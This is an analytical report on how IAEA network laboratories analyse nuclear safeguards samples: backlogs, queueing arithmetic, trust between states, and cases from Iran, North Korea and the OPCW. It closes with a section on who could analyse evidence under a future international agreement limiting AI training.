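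Losing both Russian laboratories would cut the network from 16 to 14, which might reduce capacity only modestly but would make the network less politically diverse. Only four of the 16 were outside the United States, its treaty allies and the European Commission: two in Russia, one in China and one in Brazil. Without the Russian laboratories, China's would be the only particle laboratory among those four.

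### American money in 2026

The IAEA also has reason to worry about US funding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, October 2026) describes reported limits on US funding for two leading international non-proliferation agencies. The IAEA is very probably one of them, since few international bodies verify limits on weapons of mass destruction. The State Department had identified both agencies as advancing US national security.

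A cut in payments to the IAEA would not necessarily affect the American laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department and the Air Force. They could go on analysing swipes while the agency had less to spend on inspectors, shipping and its own instruments. The IAEA would then rely even more on American laboratories, because it could afford to do less of the work itself.

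## How long does analysis take, and why do backlogs form?

In 2018, the typical environmental sample took 143 days to get from the inspector to an IAEA evaluation report. Very little of that was instrument time. Screening at Seibersdorf takes about six hours, and a large ion probe can find and measure the particles on a swipe in less than a day. Samples evidently spent most of the 143 days in transit or waiting for someone to work on them.

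The figure, from the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), is a median, so half the samples took at least that long. The agency marks this annual report for official use only, which helps explain why newer figures are hard to find.

### Where the days go

A swipe that goes to an outside laboratory is shipped twice, first from the site to Seibersdorf and then from there to the laboratory, and each shipment can involve customs forms.

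Between the journeys, the swipe waits for screening and then for the IAEA to choose a laboratory, and it waits again once it arrives there. Analysts have to calibrate their instrument and measure blanks whether they have one swipe or ten, so they have good reason to let a batch build up. Bulk analysis takes longer than particle analysis because of the chemistry involved.

Once the measurements are in, the IAEA's evaluators have to write them up. In 2018 they wrote 282 reports covering 489 samples, so many reports must have combined several samples. A finished result may therefore have had to wait for the others in its report.

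The 2018 report does not divide the 143 days among these stages. The total had fallen from 231 days in 2012, and the IAEA attributed most of the fall to quicker screening and distribution of samples and to shorter analysis times at the laboratories. Since screening takes only hours, much of the time saved before dispatch probably came from leaving fewer samples waiting.

The IAEA analyses uranium samples from declared stock at Seibersdorf, without sending them on to another laboratory. They still took a median of 118 days in 2018, only 25 fewer than environmental samples. In 2012 the difference was 118 days. The two kinds of sample need different chemistry and transport, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doing all the work in-house would not by itself produce results within weeks.

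### The record since 2005

The oldest figures are from 2005, when GAO reported that a sample took two to three months to analyse on average and sometimes as long as six. Even a high-priority sample took at least three weeks. These figures came from officials at the US Defense Department and the Air Force laboratory. The number of samples from Iran and Libya had risen by about 100 between 2003 and 2004, and the network could not keep up.

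These figures cover analysis only, whereas the IAEA's later ones run from collection to the evaluation report:

| Year | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2 to 3 months on average, up to 6 | Analysis of a sample |
| 2005 | At least 3 weeks | Analysis of a high-priority sample |
| 2012 | 231 days | Median, collection to evaluation report |
| 2014 | 167 days | Same |
| 2015 | 156 days | Same |
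| 2016 | 195 days | Same |
| 2017 | 157 days | Same |
| 2018 | 143 days | Same |
| 2024 | One month longer than in 2019 | Average time to process a sample fully |

The 2005 average leaves out at least some of the shipping, screening and evaluation that the 2012 median includes, so the table does not show that the work took more than twice as long in 2012 as in 2005.

The 39-day rise in the median in 2016 is harder to interpret. Laboratories completed 819 analyses that year, 29 per cent more than in 2015, but in 2017 they completed 940 and the median fell, so a heavy workload cannot be the whole explanation. The median may have risen partly because laboratories were clearing old samples. A sample affects the median only once its analysis is finished, so a laboratory working through its backlog can look slower than one that leaves its oldest samples untouched.

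The improvement did not last. Balsley and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a sample took a month longer than in 2019, mainly because the existing laboratories could not process samples any faster. If the 2019 figure was close to the 143 days of 2018, a sample took between five and six months by 2024. The IAEA's August 2025 account of its laboratories mentions timeliness indicators but gives no turnaround time.

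The number of samples has also fallen and risen again. Inspectors took 590 environmental samples in 2004, according to GAO, but about 300 a year a decade later. The total reached 420 in 2018, 600 in 2023 and 633 in 2024. If the IAEA has counted samples the same way throughout, the doubling that Balsley and colleagues describe has brought the total back to slightly above its level in 2004, when the network was already overloaded. The network now has more laboratories but seems to have fallen behind again.

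### The arithmetic of a queue

Little's law, named after the American operations researcher John Little, connects the size of a queue with the time spent in it:

samples in process = samples arriving per year × years each sample takes

If the laboratories receive 600 samples a year and each sample spends three months in process, there are 600 × 0.25, or 150, samples in process at a time. If each takes four months, there are 200. This relationship holds whatever order the laboratories work in, provided that over time about as many samples leave as arrive.

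Applied to the IAEA's own figures, it gives a rough idea of the backlog. In 2018, 420 samples at 143 days each would have meant about 165 in process. In 2024, 633 samples at 173 days, which is the 2018 figure plus a month, would have meant about 300. Of the 135 additional samples, about 83 come from the growth in collection and 52 from the extra month. (The law strictly requires averages, and 143 days is a median, so the true numbers could be somewhat different.)

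A small shortfall each year was enough to produce this increase of 135 samples over six years. On average, about 22 more samples came in than went out each year, or roughly 4 per cent of those collected.

Sending each sample to two laboratories doubles the number of analyses. In the illustration, 600 samples a year require 1,200 analyses, so 300 are in process at any time if each takes three months, or 400 if each takes four. The IAEA also has to wait for the slower laboratory. If each laboratory has an even chance of finishing within two months, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both finish in that time is one in four.

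The number of analyses per sample has fallen. Laboratories analysed 928 subsamples in 2018, or 2.2 for every sample collected that year, and 1,240 in 2024, or 2.0 per sample. At the 2018 ratio, the 2024 samples would have needed about 1,400 analyses, roughly 160 more than the laboratories did. The IAEA may have ordered fewer analyses per sample to save capacity, or some of those 160 may still have been pending. Collection grew by 51 per cent from 2018 to 2024, while analysis grew by only 34 per cent.

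Little's law does not explain why a laboratory slows down. One reason is that waiting times rise steeply as a laboratory approaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, samples arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the laboratory works on one at a time. The average time in years is then

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of samples the laboratory can analyse in a year and λ is the number it receives. A laboratory that can analyse 100 samples a year and receives 80 takes 18 days on average. With 90 samples it takes 37 days, and with 95 it takes 73. The last five samples double the time for all of them.

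Real laboratories receive samples in batches, and the IAEA can send samples elsewhere when one laboratory is busy, so the exact numbers would differ from the model's. But the model still shows a drawback of concentrating work in a few laboratories, because an instrument that is always busy has no spare capacity when inspectors return from a difficult country with a hundred more samples. A network that can normally handle 50 more samples a year than it receives needs two years to clear a surge of 100.

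### Ways to shorten the wait

The IAEA can put urgent samples first, which barely delays the others as long as few are urgent. If 60 of 600 samples take three weeks when the average is 13, each saves ten weeks, and the other 540 take about one week longer. If the IAEA marks half the samples urgent, the other half take 23 weeks, even if it could still finish the urgent ones in three. An urgent label can also hint at a sample's origin. An analyst who receives a coded swipe marked urgent while one country's enrichment plant is all over the news may well guess where it came from.

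Adding capacity is a better way to handle steady growth. Balsley and colleagues report that the IAEA was asking existing members to take more environmental samples while it looked for new laboratories, especially for bulk analysis and for particle analysis of uranium. The IAEA's own clean laboratory also raised its output from 99 subsamples in 2017 to 123 in 2018, though this was still only 13 per cent of the total.

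Recruiting new laboratories is slow. In July 2012 the IAEA was reviewing additional laboratories in nine countries, according to GAO. Three of those countries, Argentina, Belgium and Finland, still had no laboratory in the network in August 2025. The network grew from 15 outside laboratories in 2005 to 19 in 2012, 22 in 2018 and 26 in 2025, about one every two years. The network cannot keep up with a doubling of samples in a decade at that pace.

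Cutting a day from the measurement can shorten the five-month process by much more than a day, because a faster instrument also shortens the queue in front of it. A laboratory that needs three days of instrument time per sample and runs for 300 days a year can analyse 100 samples a year. If it needs only two days per sample, it can analyse 150. With 90 samples arriving each year, the average time in the simple model falls from 37 days to 6.

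This works only if the instrument is causing the delay. If the laboratory is short of chemists, or the IAEA is short of evaluators, samples will pile up there instead. The IAEA said in 2018 that new modelling tools and automated reports had made evaluation more efficient, and in 2025 that changes to its databases and working methods had allowed analysts to produce more.

Inspectors can analyse some nuclear material samples on site instead of shipping them. They use a system called COMPUCEA to measure the enrichment of uranium gas from enrichment plants, and the IAEA says this speeds up the detection of undeclared highly enriched gas by removing the constraints of shipment. Swipes are much harder to analyse on site because the analyst needs a clean room, and an enrichment plant is an especially poor location for one.

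The remaining option is to take fewer samples. A 10 per cent cut from the 2024 level would save about 125 analyses a year, more than the large instrument in Karlsruhe can do. Inspectors can make a sensible guess from a site's history about which swipes will be uninteresting, but a state that wanted to hide something would prefer to do it where inspectors had stopped looking. Collection may already have fallen. The 2025 total that Xinhua reported suggests a drop, and if swipes account for part of it, the backlog may have shrunk without any new capacity.

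Most of these remedies cost money, and the IAEA is short of it. The opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) attributes the shortage to late payment by the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the annual budget. In June 2026 the Director General warned that, without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. Governments that fund their own laboratories could still offer extra analyses, but the IAEA has to pay for the accompanying screening, shipping and evaluation.

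### Laboratory time and diplomatic time in Iran

The Iranian cases show how much of a long delay can have nothing to do with laboratories. For four sites, the dates of sampling and of the IAEA's first report to its Board give an upper limit on the time that analysis took:

| Site | Inspectors took swipes | IAEA reported the particles to the Board | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months |
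| Marivan and Varamin | August and September 2020 | February 2021 | 5 to 6 months |
| Fordow | 22 January 2023 | 28 February 2023 | 37 days |

The laboratories may have finished their analyses well before the reporting dates, because the IAEA normally raises a surprising result with the state concerned before reporting it to the Board. It may also order more analyses to confirm the result.

Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, shows how quickly the system can work when results are urgent. Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 per cent there, but the swipes contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent, close to weapon grade. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations during a change in the process, and by the end of May the IAEA had no further questions. At the 2018 median of 143 days, the evaluation report would have arrived in mid-June, and the agency would not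 have known for almost five months that there was anything to ask about. That is too slow for a plant whose product a state could turn into weapon material within weeks.

At Marivan and Varamin, the longest delay in reporting the particles to the Board was the wait for access. The IAEA asked for access in January 2020, and Iran refused. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and inspectors got in about seven months after the original request. Collecting the swipes, having them analysed and reporting the findings then took at most six months.

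The rest of the investigation took far longer. According to Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Iran repeatedly either did not answer or gave answers that were not technically credible. In June 2025, more than six years after the sampling at Turquzabad, the agency concluded that the three locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Even if analysis had taken all nine months before the first report to the Board, that would be only about an eighth of the total time.

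A building may lose its particles while diplomats argue about access, whereas a sealed swipe keeps its particles while it waits for a laboratory. Grossi said that Iran had tried to sanitise the locations and that this had impeded verification. Slow analysis can add to this problem when inspectors need a result to decide where to sample next, because the state has more time to clean up before they return.

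The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries tried to limit the time spent on diplomacy by committing the parties to resolve any request for access within 24 days. The procedure was still untested when GAO reported on it in 2016. A full 24-day dispute followed by the three-week minimum for analysis that officials had described in 2005 would have taken 45 days, not counting shipping or evaluation. IAEA officials told GAO that their existing technical resources were sufficient for the deal. They expected to need about $10 million a year in additional funding and planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to the work on Iran.

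By 2026 access had again become the obstacle. On 29 January the agency wrote to Iran asking for reports on nuclear facilities affected by military attacks and for access to verify them. The IAEA (2026) said that without these it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Until inspectors could enter those facilities, laboratories would have no new swipes from them to analyse.

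## Why should an accused state trust results from other states' laboratories?

When the IAEA asks a government to explain a uranium particle, the laboratory that found it may belong to a rival government, or even to its armed forces. The accused government might suspect the laboratory of inventing the finding. It might also suspect laboratories of hiding findings about friendly countries, so that only unfriendly ones have to answer questions. Even a laboratory that reports honestly to the IAEA could leak the same results to its own government. Suspicion alone can be enough to stop a government from cooperating, even if the laboratory has done none of these things.

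### Codes, second laboratories, controls and spare cloths

The IAEA's main precautions are the code number on each sample, a second laboratory, blind control samples, and the unopened cloths in its archive. They work much better against some of these dangers than against others:

| Danger | Code number | Second laboratory | Blind controls | Archived cloths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | A cheat may accuse a friend by mistake | Exposes a large invented population of particles | Miss cheating aimed at one country | Another laboratory can search them |
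| Hidden finding | A cheat cannot tell whom to protect | May report the missing particle | Miss cheating aimed at one country | Allow a later search |
| Leak | Leaves the result without a country's name | Adds another possible leak | No protection | No protection |
| Unfounded suspicion | Helps if the state trusts the IAEA to keep the code secret | Helps if the two governments are rivals | Help if outsiders can see the scores | Help if the state trusts whoever opens them |

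Even a laboratory that knew which country a sample came from would struggle to invent a convincing result, because it would have to make up values for a full set of isotopes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 can indicate the enrichment method. A particle with the wrong ratio would look out of place in a centrifuge plant.

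A dishonest analyst could instead put a real speck of enriched uranium on the cloth. Measuring that cloth again would confirm the false result. The spare cloths from the same duct would not carry the speck, because they had never been in that laboratory. But a genuine rare particle may also be on only one cloth, so clean spares would weaken the accusation without disproving it.

A government is best protected from a mistaken accusation if the IAEA never builds a case on one particle analyzed by one laboratory. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a confrontation with a state should rest on very strong evidence "with virtually no chance of error".

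Leaks are harder to guard against, because the IAEA can compare two laboratories' results but cannot see who else has read them.

All four precautions also depend on the IAEA's own staff, who keep the key to the codes, choose the laboratories, prepare the controls and store the cloths. The precautions offer little reassurance to a government that thinks the IAEA is under American influence. According to GAO, the United States was paying over 34 per cent of the safeguards budget in 2004 and gave an estimated $27.2 million more in technical support, some of it for analysing environmental samples. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that safeguards "cannot be seen as a U.S. operation" if the IAEA was to stay credible.

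### Can a laboratory guess whose dust it has?

A distinctive mixture of isotopes can reveal which country a sample came from if few countries have the kind of plant that produces it. The structure of a particle also helps identify the country, because it depends on the temperature at which the particle formed, and therefore on the process used. An outside laboratory that received an urgent swipe covered in uranium enriched to 60 per cent in February 2023 would have had little doubt that it came from Iran.

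News reports can narrow down the date. Iran's official news agency reported within about a week that Iran had handed over the Parchin samples, according to Ynetnews' *Iran gives samples from military site to nuclear inspectors* (2015). The IAEA itself announced that it would analyse the swipes it took in Syria in 2024.

Suppose a laboratory receives 20 coded swipes in the month after a well-publicised inspection, two of them from the inspected country. An analyst who picks a swipe at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking one of those two. If both carry an unusual mixture of uranium that appears on only one of the other 18, an analyst who picks one of the three swipes with that mixture has a 67 per cent chance of being right. If the IAEA adds two blind controls with the same mixture, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

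A laboratory that can guess a sample's country correctly 67 per cent of the time would take a serious risk by falsifying results, because one time in three it would falsify another country's result. That accuracy may be enough for a leak, because the laboratory's government can compare the result with satellite images and its own intelligence, and it loses little if the guess is wrong.

Such a leak could be valuable even if the swipe showed nothing illegal. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that emissions from an enrichment or fuel plant can contain information about the process, which a competitor might want. It expected repackaging at Seibersdorf to help. Repackaging removes the plant's name, but the laboratory still has to receive the dust that contains the information about the process.

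The IAEA could keep the most recognisable samples at Seibersdorf, as it planned to do with those from Parchin. The clean laboratory probably has enough capacity for samples from a few accused countries. But the accused government would then have to trust the IAEA's own laboratory, without a second one to confirm the result.

### Two laboratories out of sixteen

Suppose the IAEA draws two laboratories at random from 16, five of which are in one state. On the 2022 list of outside swipe laboratories, that state was the United States. There are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs. Both laboratories are in that state in 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, or 8.3 per cent, and exactly one is in 5 × 11 = 55 pairs. At least one laboratory is therefore in that state in 65 pairs, or 54.2 per cent.

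A rule that the two laboratories must be in different states would prevent any government from supplying both results. It would exclude 12 pairs, ten from the state with five laboratories and one each from Australia and Russia, which had two laboratories each on the 2022 list. Of the remaining 108 pairs, 55 (50.9 per cent) would still include a laboratory from the state with five, a share only slightly lower than without the rule.

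The rule helps a government even less if it sees the United States and its allies as a single side. Twelve of the 16 laboratories belonged to the United States, its treaty allies or the European Commission. Both laboratories come from this group in 55 per cent of possible pairs without the rule and 50.9 per cent with it.

These figures treat all 16 laboratories as interchangeable, although some do only bulk analysis. For two searches for rare particles, the rule would not exclude any pair of laboratories, because eight of the nine outside particle laboratories already belonged to different states and the ninth to the Commission. In 21 of the 36 possible pairs (58 per cent), both laboratories would come from the United States, its allies or the Commission.

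The IAEA could require one laboratory from outside that group. But for particle analysis, the only ones are one in China and one in Russia, so one of these two would have to take part in every disputed case. Other governments might worry that these laboratories would hide a finding to protect a friendly state.

How far an accused state can trust the results depends heavily on what the IAEA does when two laboratories disagree. Accepting a finding from either laboratory would allow one to incriminate an innocent state, while requiring both to report it would allow one to protect a guilty state. If each laboratory independently had a 10 per cent chance of being willing to invent a finding against a particular country, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one would do so and a 1 per cent chance that both would. The IAEA can avoid relying on either rule by going back for more samples,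 but only if the state lets it in.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. That May, it told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in spring 1990. It said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, and that its scientists had also separated a few grams in 1975.

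According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and swipes from inside the glove boxes where staff had handled the purified product. The plant's technicians had to improvise to reach the most radioactive waste, and North Korean officials said some of them received excessive doses of radiation.

The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, where the clean laboratory did not yet exist, analysed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States. Albright does not say which laboratory obtained which result. Some of the evidence came from laboratories in the United States, which North Korea called "a belligerent party".

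One set of measurements used radioactive decay to date the plutonium. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If the separation removed all the americium, the age in years is

t = ln(1 + R) / 0.0485

where R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. A ratio of 0.05 means an age of about one year, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. The results from the glove boxes suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

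Purifying the same plutonium again would have reset its measured age, so these dates did not prove that there was more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The mix of isotopes was harder to explain. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel rods, plutonium-240 should have made up the same share of the plutonium in both. The shares differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, so it should have yielded more plutonium.

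The measurements could not show how much plutonium was missing. It was a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from North Korea's research reactor, but it could have been several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb, if the fuel came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 work had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for variations in irradiation. It produced few operating records to support this. Some US and IAEA officials thought its account of how the reactor had run could explain a few discrepancies, but not the results from the glove boxes. In these explanations, North Korea accepted the laboratories' measurements but disputed the IAEA's conclusions.

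The IAEA then asked to take samples at two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. The United States had supplied satellite images of both, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and objecting to the use of third-party information. The IAEA replied that earlier samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

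On 25 February 1993 the Board called for access. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. In its statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and IAEA officials of taking the American side. It also complained of "dual criteria", saying the agency tacitly approved of nuclear armament by Japan and South Korea. It did not accuse any laboratory of falsifying a result. Hans Blix, then Director General, called the attacks on his staff's impartiality unfair.

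On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying the IAEA access to information and sites. The laboratories' results had given the IAEA grounds to ask for access, and North Korea's refusal was enough for the finding, so the Board did not have to rule on the disputed isotope ratios. The IAEA still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had separated, and at the end of 1995 it could not verify that North Korea's declaration was complete.

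The dispute strengthened the case for the IAEA to have its own clean laboratory, though its work in Iraq had probably started the project. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the IAEA had to be able to confirm results itself, especially positive ones, to keep its credibility with inspected states. It did not give North Korea as the reason, though that was an obvious recent example. The same study reported that the United States was paying $1.5 million of the building's $3 million cost, so the IAEA relied partly on American money to reduce its dependence on other governments' laboratories.

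### What other governments have objected to

Other accused governments have also disputed the origin of uranium more than the laboratories' measurements of it. Syria said the uranium particles found at Dair Alzour came from the missiles Israel had used to destroy the building. In 2009 the IAEA called this unlikely, because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match uranium munitions.

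Iran had more success with a similar argument. After inspectors found highly enriched uranium there in 2003, Iran said that second-hand centrifuge parts had arrived contaminated. Pakistan, where the parts came from, gave the IAEA some components to swipe. In 2005 the agency reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. An accused state can therefore benefit from other countries' laboratories if its explanation is true and the IAEA can find samples for comparison.

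Iran has been less conciliatory about the particles from Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. It called the IAEA's work "unprofessional" and "unfair", according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Calls IAEA’s Work ‘Unprofessional’ Before Talks on Ending Standoff* (2021), and in June 2025 it complained of a "politicized approach". The agency replied that Iran still had to explain the particles.

Iran's most detailed complaint is about leaks. Its 20-page letter to the agency, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), said that Western media regularly obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board had met to discuss them. More than 1,000 people, including some who had left their countries' missions in Vienna, had access to the website that carried the reports. Iran also accused Olli Heinonen, the former deputy director general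 who later criticised the sampling at Parchin, of breaching confidentiality.

The letter ended with 13 proposals, none about the outside laboratories. One was for a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, modelled on that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Iran's complaint is plausible where it concerns the reports, because a report that names the country, the site and the enrichment is much more useful to a journalist or a spy than a coded laboratory result.

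The IAEA had rules against such leaks long before the letter. Its statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. In 1997 the Board endorsed procedures for protecting safeguards information. But these rules bind the agency's staff more directly than the diplomats who receive its reports. By September 2026 Iran was claiming that information exposed by earlier breaches had later been used to help sabotage its nuclear sites, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026).

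No network laboratory has been publicly proven to have falsified a safeguards result. After three decades of swipe sampling this is somewhat reassuring, but the IAEA does not publish the laboratories' individual reports, and a laboratory that quietly left a particle out of its report might never be caught.

Honest mistakes have happened. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that contamination had occurred several times at network laboratories, perhaps because some were not used to such strict quality control. In the trials before swipe sampling became routine, one site yielded a particle enriched to 30 per cent that was unrelated to any work there. A previous visitor may have brought it in. Contamination is therefore a reasonable explanation for an accused government to raise, though it may be wrong.

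### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW, which is based in The Hague and monitors the ban on chemical weapons, also sends samples to national laboratories, but it is much more open than the IAEA about how good they are. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, including four under suspension. Iran, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States all had at least one designated laboratory.

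A designated laboratory needs outside accreditation and must normally take an official proficiency test every year. It must have received three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. The four laboratories that fell short, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, are presumably the four under suspension. Three of those countries are American allies, which suggests that the grading does not favour the American side.

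In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, participants had to identify seven chemicals that the organisers had added to samples. A South Korean laboratory helped to prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven with sufficient data and received an A. Eight received a B, three a C and two a D. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take another test.

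The OPCW publishes these grades under the laboratories' names, whereas the published NUSIMEP results identify nuclear laboratories only by code. Iran's laboratory received an A, as did both Russian laboratories, both Chinese laboratories, Porton Down in Britain and Livermore in the United States. A government whose scientists have passed the same test can judge for itself how demanding it is. However, the grades are weak evidence of whether a laboratory would cheat on a real sample.

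The OPCW can also avoid any one country's laboratories more easily than the IAEA can. If the OPCW drew two laboratories at random from the 25 not under suspension, at least one would be American in 15.7 per cent of cases, and both would be in only 0.3 per cent. If the IAEA drew two from the 16 nuclear laboratories, at least one would be American in 54.2 per cent of cases.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the inspected site. The inspected state may also keep a portion of each sample and have its own scientists measure it. Splitting a sample works well for a liquid but less well for a swipe, because the two halves of a cloth may carry different particles.

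The treaty banning nuclear tests names 16 radionuclide laboratories, each in a different country, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They analyse samples from the treaty's monitoring stations, which look for radioactive traces of explosions. Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues report in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* that 14 of the laboratories were certified by July 2025. Since 2006, the laboratories had analysed 4,587 particulate samples, of which 3,700 were routine quality checks on the stations. The laboratories take a proficiency test every year. Assessors normally visit every three years and usually find 10 to 20 things to correct, even at certified laboratories.

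### Russia and the Spiez laboratory, 2018

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, the OPCW took its own samples. Two designated laboratories examined samples from the patients and two others examined environmental samples, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok nerve agent.

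On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that one of the laboratories was in Spiez, Switzerland, and that Moscow had confidential information from it. He cited a report dated 27 March, according to RFE/RL. He said the Swiss had found another chemical weapon, BZ, and a BZ precursor. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he said the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held BZ, while Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it. He asked why the OPCW had left the BZ finding out of its report.

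The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied four days later. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the precursor was in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared, and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two designated laboratories had found and reported it, as they should have. Üzümcü said they had identified no chemical besides the poison. Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog’s Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

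Üzümcü's explanation is more convincing. Laboratories routinely receive such controls, and a report from one of them would list whatever the control contained. Someone who read that report without knowing which sample was the control could easily take the precursor for evidence from Salisbury. Lavrov may have made this mistake, or he may have known that the precursor came from the control.

But the OPCW's secrecy made the explanation hard for outsiders to check. To protect the laboratories, the OPCW does not give governments the full reports, because these might reveal which laboratories did the work. It had also refused Russia's request to name them. A Spiez spokesman quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) said that the laboratory's contract required confidentiality, so it could neither confirm nor deny what Lavrov had said.

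An organisation could prepare for such a dispute by giving several governments a sealed list of its control samples and their contents before sending the samples out. If someone later leaked a laboratory's report, those governments could open the list together and check whether the suspicious substance came from a control. The IAEA could do the same with its blind controls. Otherwise, a leaked report of highly enriched uranium might lead to an accusation against a country when the uranium came from the IAEA's own test sample.

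## Who could analyse the evidence under an international agreement on AI?

No international organisation inspects AI development today, but researchers have published several designs for how one could. Suppose a group of governments agreed that no company on their territory would train an AI model above a certain size without approval. If one government suspected another of breaking the agreement, someone would have to examine the evidence, and the accused government would want to know who employed the examiner.

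### What there would be to analyse

A current AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Companies train a model by having thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights, step by step, while working through a huge amount of data. An agreement could limit the computation used in training, forbid some kinds of training data, or ban models that are too good at dangerous tasks such as breaking into computers.

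*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check such rules. At random times, each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory and calculate the copy's hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. The company would also keep a "training transcript" containing its settings, its training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from various stages of training. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the company would have to produce transcripts that accounted for them.

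Analysts would therefore receive chip records, training logs and stored weights. To check a rule about dangerous skills, they would also need to test the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, adds evidence from outside the chip's own records, such as readings from analogue sensors that show how hard a chip has been working. It describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six layers.

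*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for rules about safety, because computation is easier to check. Ideally, governments might approve a model only after seeing a convincing case that it is safe, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what that case should contain.

Collecting the evidence would itself be a large job. Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million advanced chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a large forbidden training run within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips, so 30 million chips would take about 700.

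### Who would do the analysis?

In Shavit's scheme, the company loads its transcript onto a "trusted cluster" instead of handing it to a foreign analyst. The cluster is a set of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. It repeats parts of the training and reports only whether the company has passed. A trusted third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit cites the IAEA several times, for its inspectors and for keeping some of its detection methods secret, but never mentions its laboratories.

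*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers nuclear inspections in much more detail. The main text mentions that IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces and send the samples to laboratories, but does not discuss who runs the laboratories or why a government should believe them. Baker was mainly interested in whether states would let inspectors in, and what they would give up by doing so.

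In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) proposed a "neutral mutually verified data center". The parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither side could see the data inside. Companies' own data centres would produce hashes of what their chips had done, using either security features that some AI chips already have or new devices attached to the network cables. The neutral centre would later check the real files against those hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules. The arms control example in the executive summary is missile treaties, under which the two sides inspected each other without a laboratory network.

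*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) comes closest to treating the IAEA as a set of tools to borrow from. It assesses 24 of them and takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The three it discusses at length, none of which requires a laboratory, are a database of public information, voluntary reporting, and lists of everything a facility holds.

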